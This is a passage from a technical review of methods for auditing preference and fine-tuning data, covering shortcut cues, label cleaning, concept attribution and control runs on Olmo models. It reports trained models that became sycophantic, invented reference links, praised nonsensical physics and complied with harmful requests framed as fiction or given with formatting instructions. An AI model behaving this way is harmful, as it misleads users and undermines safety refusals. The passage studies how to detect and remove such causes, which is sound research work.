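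Even removing the prompt doesn't fully hide what the user asked. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted people's choices from numerical summaries of the responses, and adding the prompt didn't improve the predictions. They suggest that it is often possible to infer the request from the response. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" includes both the destination and the budget.

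A score near 50% doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either, because it rules out only clues that the chosen features and this kind of classifier can detect. Matching the chosen and rejected responses on a suspicious feature may also fail to fix the real problem. When Wang and colleagues evened out average lengths in their safety data, the model remained almost as harmful.

### How much the opening gives away

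Another test is to cut off the end of every response and check how well a model can still learn the preferences. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on three datasets, keeping only the first part of each response. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
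|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

With the Skywork data, a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response scored half a point higher than one trained on whole responses. That overall gain could easily be chance, but the changes within categories were larger. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%. With UltraFeedback, shortening the responses brought no gain, although training on half of each response worked almost as well as training on all of it.

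DPO gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.5% before training to 24.9% after training on either full Skywork responses or the first 40% of each response. With only the first 25%, it was 21.1%, so there was no benefit.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated near the beginning of a response. This can be harmless, as in their example of two responses about whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, where the first sentence of each contains the answer. But a compliment, a stock refusal or a leaked preface in the opening can also reveal the label.

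Cutting each response to the same percentage of its length also leaves a length clue. If a 500-word response and a 250-word response are both cut to their first 40%, they become 200 and 100 words, so one is still twice as long as the other. Keeping the same number of words from both would separate the effect of the opening from the effect of length.

The most informative check on a new dataset compares reward model accuracy on a very short opening of each response with accuracy on the full response. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, reward models averaged 70.5% with the first tenth of each response and 88% with all of it. If the first tenth does nearly as well as the whole, the developer should read a few hundred openings. If it doesn't, later text may still carry an unwanted signal, as it seems to in the Olmo pairs that increased sycophancy.

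### Relabelling, removing and flipping

The checks so far don't test whether the labels are correct. To do that, a developer can have people or several models judge the pairs again. Models are cheaper and can cover the whole dataset. A judge that compares the two responses should see them in both orders. The developer then has to decide what to do with pairs where the new judgments contradict the original label.

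In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two methods had GPT-4o score both responses, then either removed the pair or flipped its label if the scores contradicted the label. Two more trained eight reward models on the dataset and removed or flipped the pairs with the smallest gap in score. Four removed or flipped pairs when either a majority or all of six public reward models disagreed with the label. Two used tags from a model to keep only complex or varied prompts. The last three measured how much the prompt helped a model predict the response, on the theory that a response unrelated to its prompt is poor training data.

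Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting data with SFT and then DPO, and scored Llama's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
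| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Small reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs was worse each time, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it gave half the score of no cleaning. Reading 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs showed that many had prompts too vague to answer well, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product details, so neither order of the responses would be useful. Some of the original labels were also right, so swapping made them wrong.

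Pairs with two bad responses also explain part of the gap between filtering with one judge and filtering with six. When both responses are harmful, GPT-4o still has to pick one, so about half the time it agrees with the label and the pair is kept. Six reward models tend to split their votes on such a pair, so it is more likely to be removed.

The results vary more than the table shows. Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote removal with four other base models. Across all five models, including Llama-3-8B, removal raised the score in all ten runs on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The method may be most useful on data with many pairs of harmful responses.

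Using six reward models to clean the data and a seventh to grade the outcome is also somewhat circular. Reward models often score the same kinds of answers highly, so a model trained on data cleaned by one group should produce answers that another reward model scores well. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained with and without cleaning, but they counted ties as successes, so the score could exceed 50% even if the two models were equally good. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs with a small reward gap scored 68% on this measure but lowered the average reward.

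Nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how many bad pairs each method found or how many good ones it discarded. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* makes a similar criticism of studies that select pairs with outside models, which usually judge the selection by overall performance without examining whether each selected pair helps. It instead estimates each pair's influence on a separate validation set, which takes more compute than asking a judge.

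Disagreement between models and human labels is still a good guide to which pairs people should check. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied a reward model that had trained on HH-RLHF and still ranked 26% of its pairs the opposite way from the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo, labelling the pairs independently, agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched them both before and after this training, but on only 34% of those where it contradicted them both times. Either the human labels in that second group were often mistaken or the two models' rankings differed from people's preferences in the same way, and a person would have to read the pairs to find out.

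### Putting names to the differences

A classifier or a panel of reward models can flag a pair without explaining what is wrong with it. Revel and colleagues offer one way to get an explanation, which they call feature imprint. GPT-4 Turbo marked every HH-RLHF response for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted the reward model's scores with

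$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with one of its responses, $r(t)$ is its score, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if it has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two sides of pair $i$ have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The imprint $\beta_\tau$ is how much feature $\tau$ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

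Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from about −8 to 7. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the reward model still favoured eloquent text, but less than before. A developer can measure these imprints before training the main model, but doing so requires training a reward model, which here had only 435 million parameters. A larger drawback is that someone has to choose which features to measure beforehand.

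Movva and colleagues let the data supply the features. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, here applied to these differences instead of a model's internal activity, reduces each one to about four active features out of 32.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. Another model applies the description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the two don't match.
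3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the intended way before paying anyone to compare them.

On seven datasets, mostly with human labels, the features recovered about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model captured. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though in many of those pairs the refusal was right and the other response was unsafe. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests carried a 14-point penalty. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences.

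Other preferences could mislead a model even though they are reasonable in context. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. The annotators leaned politically left or centre, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these preferences might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

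Movva and colleagues then flipped the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2 right, up from 8.9%. Guessing would get 25%. Its other scores barely changed. Flipping worked here, unlike in PrefCleanBench, probably because the researchers had identified a specific fault for which the opposite label was usually correct, whereas a vote against a label doesn't identify the fault.

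The researchers left out mathematics and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. On a dataset meant to teach accuracy, the method would describe most of the differences between chosen and rejected responses but miss differences in correctness.

### Surprises in the Olmo data

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for concepts inside the model to be trained. They ran Olmo 3's preference data through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had finished SFT, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which internal features each response activated. They then grouped features that tended to appear together into concepts.

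They grouped pairs by the concepts in both responses, ignoring which response was chosen. For each group and concept, they measured how much more often the concept appeared on the chosen side than on the rejected side, then subtracted the same figure for all other pairs. Without this subtraction, many concepts would look rewarded just because chosen responses are longer. They kept a result only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

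A second version of this check groups pairs by prompt. Unlike an overall count of refusals, it distinguishes a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

To test the predictions, the team trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The first version predicted the changes with an R² of 0.9 and the prompt-based version with 0.58. The second figure is lower partly because the prompt groups are small, often around 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from the preference data, so neither figure shows how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts from other sources.

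Those small groups contained some of the oddest findings, which Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes:

- Some prompts presented harmful requests as fiction, and the chosen response played along while the rejected one refused. After DPO, a model that had previously declined to help with an illegal gun modification for a "thriller novel" tried to comply.
- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model added many more links, and almost all of them were invented.
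- The model began to praise nonsensical theories of physics, which it had previously answered in a neutral and factual way.
- A group of fan-fiction prompts asked for characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses described the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) describes the same safety problem and notes that Goodfire could trace it to individual pairs because both responses in each pair are public. Developers would probably have tested for harmful compliance anyway, but hardly any would think to test for the fish.

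Goodfire's broader tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO, but Blank and colleagues found that the same data made Olmo much more likely to abandon correct answers. They used different models and tests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. They removed the examples or individual tokens that expressed it, asked for it in the training prompts, adjusted the model's internal activity during training so that the concept was already present, or corrected the reward. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly a response shows the concept, the last method replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s$. Working this through the derivation of DPO gives

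$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\text{margin} + \lambda\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

If the added term is 2 because the chosen response has more bold text, the pair starts training with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the term is −2 because the rejected response has more bold text, the weight is 0.88. The model therefore learns most from the pairs in which the rejected response has more bold text.

Correcting the reward and removing tokens worked best against excessive formatting and mostly preserved general accuracy. Removing tokens worked less well for traits such as overconfidence, which are spread across a whole response. Goodfire reports that its fixes restored the model's refusals without losing the general gains from DPO, but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. The company sells a platform built on these methods, so an independent test would be valuable.

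All these checks look for something a person or a model can recognise in the data. But in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model.

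## Checking what a trained model took from the data

Some faults become visible only after training. A DPO run usually records three metrics that help to find them: the loss, the average reward margin and the reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). All three measure how well the model separates chosen from rejected responses, regardless of which features it uses to do so.

### Reading the training curves

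If the loss falls almost to zero within a few steps, as it did when Wang and colleagues paired GPT-4o's responses with the trained model's own, the chosen and rejected responses are very easy to tell apart. The model has more likely found a difference in style than a large difference in quality, because a model seldom picks up a new skill in a handful of steps.

To narrow down what a model took from the data, a developer can keep some preference pairs out of training, then compare reward accuracy on the training and held-out pairs with results on unrelated tests.

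| Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Other tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Near 50% | No gain | The model memorised the pairs |
| Near 100% | Near 100% | No gain | A shortcut, or a lesson the tests don't measure |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | No gain | Contradictory labels, or too little training |
| Rising slowly | Rising slowly | Gain | The model learned at least part of the intended lesson |

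Testing on held-back pairs can't reveal a shortcut on its own, because those pairs contain the same shortcut. The warning sign is accuracy that rises while benchmark results don't improve, as in the single-pair runs of Curci and colleagues.

How often a judge agrees with the labels gives a rough ceiling for the accuracy a model should reach. In the best of Geng and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 80.5% of pairs. If a model trained on that data ranked 99% of held-out pairs correctly, GPT-4o's mistakes could explain some of the gap, but most of it would probably come from the model recognising which generator wrote each response.

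The developer should also plot each source of pairs separately, because an overall accuracy of 80% could be the average of 99% on one half of the data and 61% on the other.

Papers sometimes define accuracy differently. Blank and colleagues count the pairs in which the chosen response has a higher probability than the rejected one, without adjusting for the reference model's probabilities. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, so this figure can stay low when the chosen responses are long, even if the reward accuracy is high.

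### Control runs

To find out what caused a change in behaviour, the developer has to train again with one thing altered.

| Control run | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | The direction of the preference, apart from the prompts and the amount of training |
| SFT on the chosen responses only | Imitation, apart from the comparison with the rejected responses |
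| One source of pairs at a time | The way of making pairs that produces the behaviour |
| A random subset as large as a filtered or selected one | Which pairs the model saw, apart from how many |

Blank and colleagues used all four to study sycophancy in Olmo 3. Reversing the labels made the model far less sycophantic than it had been before DPO. If sycophancy had risen with both the original and the reversed labels, the cause would have been the prompts or DPO training in general. Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment was closer to that pattern, since even reversed labels produced a small gain.

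The SFT run should also match DPO's learning rate and number of passes through the data, which Shuieh and colleagues' comparison did not.

A data source can have a different effect in a mixture than it has on its own. In Olmo 3's data, the judged pairs raised sycophancy on their own, but adding them to the delta-learning pairs seems to have reduced it. A developer who tested only the judged pairs would have blamed them for sycophancy that they seem to have lessened in the full mixture. Leaving one source out of the mixture at a time would avoid this mistake.

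Deleting a random subset of the same size is a useful comparison because deleting any data shortens training, which can weaken any behaviour. Repeated runs also help, since two runs on the same data can differ by a few points. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* trained on each filtered dataset 12 times, using four random starting points and three orderings of the data.

Controls don't always need the full dataset. For Olmo 3, 75,000 random delta-learning pairs would have been enough to find the sycophancy. But Blank and colleagues conclude that small amounts of data can't induce it, so a run that is too small would miss the problem.

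### Testing away from the training data

If a test resembles the training data, a model can pass it whether it learned a general lesson or a narrow one. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios like those in a safety test, because the test then stops detecting misbehaviour that remains in other situations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) measured how an effect fades with distance. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

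On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly further from the training data. In ordinary chat, the models trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well on most tests. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. The multiple-choice test alone would have made the documents look much more useful than they were.

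The chat tests also show why it is worth training a model on the opposite dataset. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad documents both did at least as well as the untrained copy on every chat test. Without the second model, the first model's results would have looked like a success for the good documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by drawing the model's attention to the subject of alignment. The experiment used documents, not preference pairs, and the reasoning training may have erased some of their effect, but the same comparison would work for pairs.

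Tests should therefore differ from the data in both subject and form. If the pairs teach a model to admit arithmetic mistakes in two-turn chats, one test could be a long conversation about history, and another could be a task in which the model reports on its own work with tools. The developer also needs to choose the training settings using separate tests from the final ones. Otherwise, the final results will partly reflect settings that happened to suit the final tests.

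### Tracing lost refusals in OLMo 2

When a test reveals unwanted behaviour, researchers can use data attribution to look for the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), applies this method to a fault that arose by accident. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own, but it often complied when they came with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

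The method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model behaves differently before and after DPO. The researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model complied, and only when the prompt included an instruction about form.
2. Run the SFT model over both responses to each prompt and average its internal activations across the tokens. Subtract the average for the earlier model's response from the average for the later one's. The mean of these differences over all 150 prompts is the behaviour vector.
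3. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen one's.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the behaviour vector.
5. Remove the highest-ranked pairs or switch their labels, train again from the SFT model, and repeat the test.

If $h(x, y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the calculation is

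$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad d = h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{b \cdot d}{\|b\|\,\|d\|}$$

The score is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The highest scores in the OLMo 2 data were close to 0.6. In those pairs, the chosen response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied, so the dataset gave contradictory training signals for similar requests.

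As a check, the researchers added the behaviour vector to the SFT model's activations while it generated responses. The model then complied with more of the harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but with hardly any more of the others. The final tests used 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
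| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Switch the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Drop every pair involving four of the 20 generators | 84% |

Switching the labels has a stronger effect than removing the pairs because switched pairs push the model towards refusing, whereas removal only ends the push towards complying. Goodfire concludes that many of the pairs had the wrong label, but some of the highest-ranked pairs involved crude comedy or mockery of public figures, where people could reasonably disagree about whether to refuse. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and switching labels also slightly lowered its mathematics score.

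The 84% is harder to interpret. The researchers ranked the generators in four ways, each of which picked a different four to drop, and the figure appears to come from the most successful set. Dropping four generators would also have removed about 37% of the pairs if all 20 had written the same number of responses, compared with 8% in the other two rows.

Ranking pairs by activations worked better than a language-model judge and a gradient-based method when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the smallest number tested. Scoring the dataset with activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The $30 does not include the search for the 150 prompts, which could have required scoring more than three million responses.

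The researchers also tried to find behaviours without knowing what to look for. They compared vectors from random test prompts with vectors from random training pairs and grouped those that matched. The groups included compliance with harmful requests, changes in formatting and longer greetings. Goodfire doesn't claim that this method alone would have uncovered the role of instructions about form.

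### When filtering barely beats chance

Rosser and Lee got much worse results with SFT on Olmo 3. They scored about 25,000 training examples for each of seven behaviours, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again. Their scoring methods included a judge, activation-based scores adapted from Goodfire's work, and a probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations). They also used EK-FAC, which estimates from gradients how much each example influenced the model.

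Removing the highest-scoring examples was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusal, where it clearly helped. Filtering with the probe also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the model from that run scored like the untrained one on every other behaviour too, so the run had probably failed to produce a working assistant.

Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't change how many of the trained model's answers used bold, so the habit can't have depended on bold text in the SFT data.

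To test the methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on this mixture made the model misaligned on other subjects. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Harmful share of removed examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
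| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC lowered the rate by about a third, but random removal lowered it by a quarter, so EK-FAC added little. The judge and the probe clearly worked, so bad methods alone don't explain the failure on ordinary SFT data. The judge's instructions may still have hurt its performance there. They told it to ignore a document's topic and look for compliance, deference and hedging, which are poorly suited to finding the source of bold text.

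### Concentrated and diffuse causes

The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | OLMo 2 refusals | Olmo 3 assistant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | DPO | SFT |
| Starting model | An assistant that refused these requests | A model that seldom gave usable answers |
| Data | 378,000 pairs | About 25,000 single responses |
| Behaviour | One narrow change | Seven mostly broad habits |
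| Share removed | 8% | 10% or 25% |
| Result | 63% reduction | Only refusal clearly responded |

The training method probably isn't the main reason for the different results, because filtering affected refusal under both DPO and SFT but failed on sycophancy under DPO and on most broad habits under SFT. Refusal is also easy to locate in data, since a response either declines a request or doesn't.

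If 5% of a dataset supplies 80% of the training signal for a behaviour, a perfect filter could remove those examples and leave 20% of the signal. If every example contributes equally, removing 5% of them leaves 95% of the signal. The behaviour might weaken by even less than 5%, because the remaining data may be more than enough to teach it, as with sycophancy in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found that this sycophancy grew with the number of pairs in much the same way as the model's ability to rank them, so filtering enough data to remove the sycophancy would also remove much of what the model usefully learns from the data.

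The cause can also lie outside the dataset. Rosser and Lee think their starting model had already learned most of the habits, since coding problems alone brought many of them out. Starting the model's answer with "Okay," made it behave more like the trained model without further training. The largest remaining gaps were in refusal, bold text and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better from an earlier checkpoint that had not seen chat data, which also fits this explanation. But the habit of validating feelings seems to have come partly from SFT and was still hard to filter out, so both explanations may be needed.

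Even when every training example is harmful, some can do much more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that a model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed this rate, but removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

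A ranking of training examples can be good even if removing the highest-ranked ones changes the model only slightly. When the researchers trained on 5% of the bad advice, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose. Training on only the highest-ranked examples, with a random subset of the same size as a control, is therefore a more sensitive test of a ranking than removing them. The ranking also worked best for the model that had produced it, so a developer shouldn't expect scores from another model to transfer fully.

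If neither test beats a random subset, the developer should question the ranking and consider changing how the pairs are made. If the problem comes from the generators, replacing them is likely to help more than searching for bad pairs.

### Concept Influence

Influence functions, the family of methods to which EK-FAC belongs, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They usually measure this change on a particular piece of output, so they can favour examples that merely share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure it on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". Up to a sign convention, the score for a training example $z$ is

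$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta\big[v \cdot a(x)\big]^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $v$ is the concept's direction, $a(x)$ is the model's activation on a test input $x$, and $L(z)$ is the loss on the training example $z$. The operator $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ describes how the loss curves as those weights change. The score is large when training on the example would change the activation along the concept's direction.

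For one query about violent revenge, the ordinary method highlighted groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, because the test response mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Concept Influence highlighted groups about criminality and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also show that two faster methods roughly approximate this score. Projection difference compares the activations for the training response with those for the model's own answer, along the direction $v$. Vector filter uses only the training response. Goodfire's pair score has nearly the same form as projection difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own answer. The last column of the table below extrapolates the measured times to a dataset the size of Olmo 3's.

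| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Hours for 260,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 4 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 10 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 84 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 85 |

The times for the last two methods don't include computing $H^{-1}$, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

The researchers tested all four on SFT data in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong. Concept Influence separated the two halves best overall. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test, as with harmful opinions and medical advice. They became unreliable on flawed mathematics solutions, where vector filter sometimes failed completely. This matters for preference data because the side effects that are hardest to explain often appear on subjects very different from that of the pairs.

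Studies don't agree on which method works best. Kowal and colleagues found gradient-based scores the most robust. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, however, EK-FAC barely beat random removal, while a judge found nearly all the harmful advice. A judge is a sensible first choice when the harm is obvious from reading the text.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a dataset of conversations written by people. SFT on all the English data raised Qwen2-7B's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but its "evil" score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Larger training sets generally made the model less safe in this experiment, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data. Comparing this model with one trained on a random 5% would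 separate that effect from the choice of examples.
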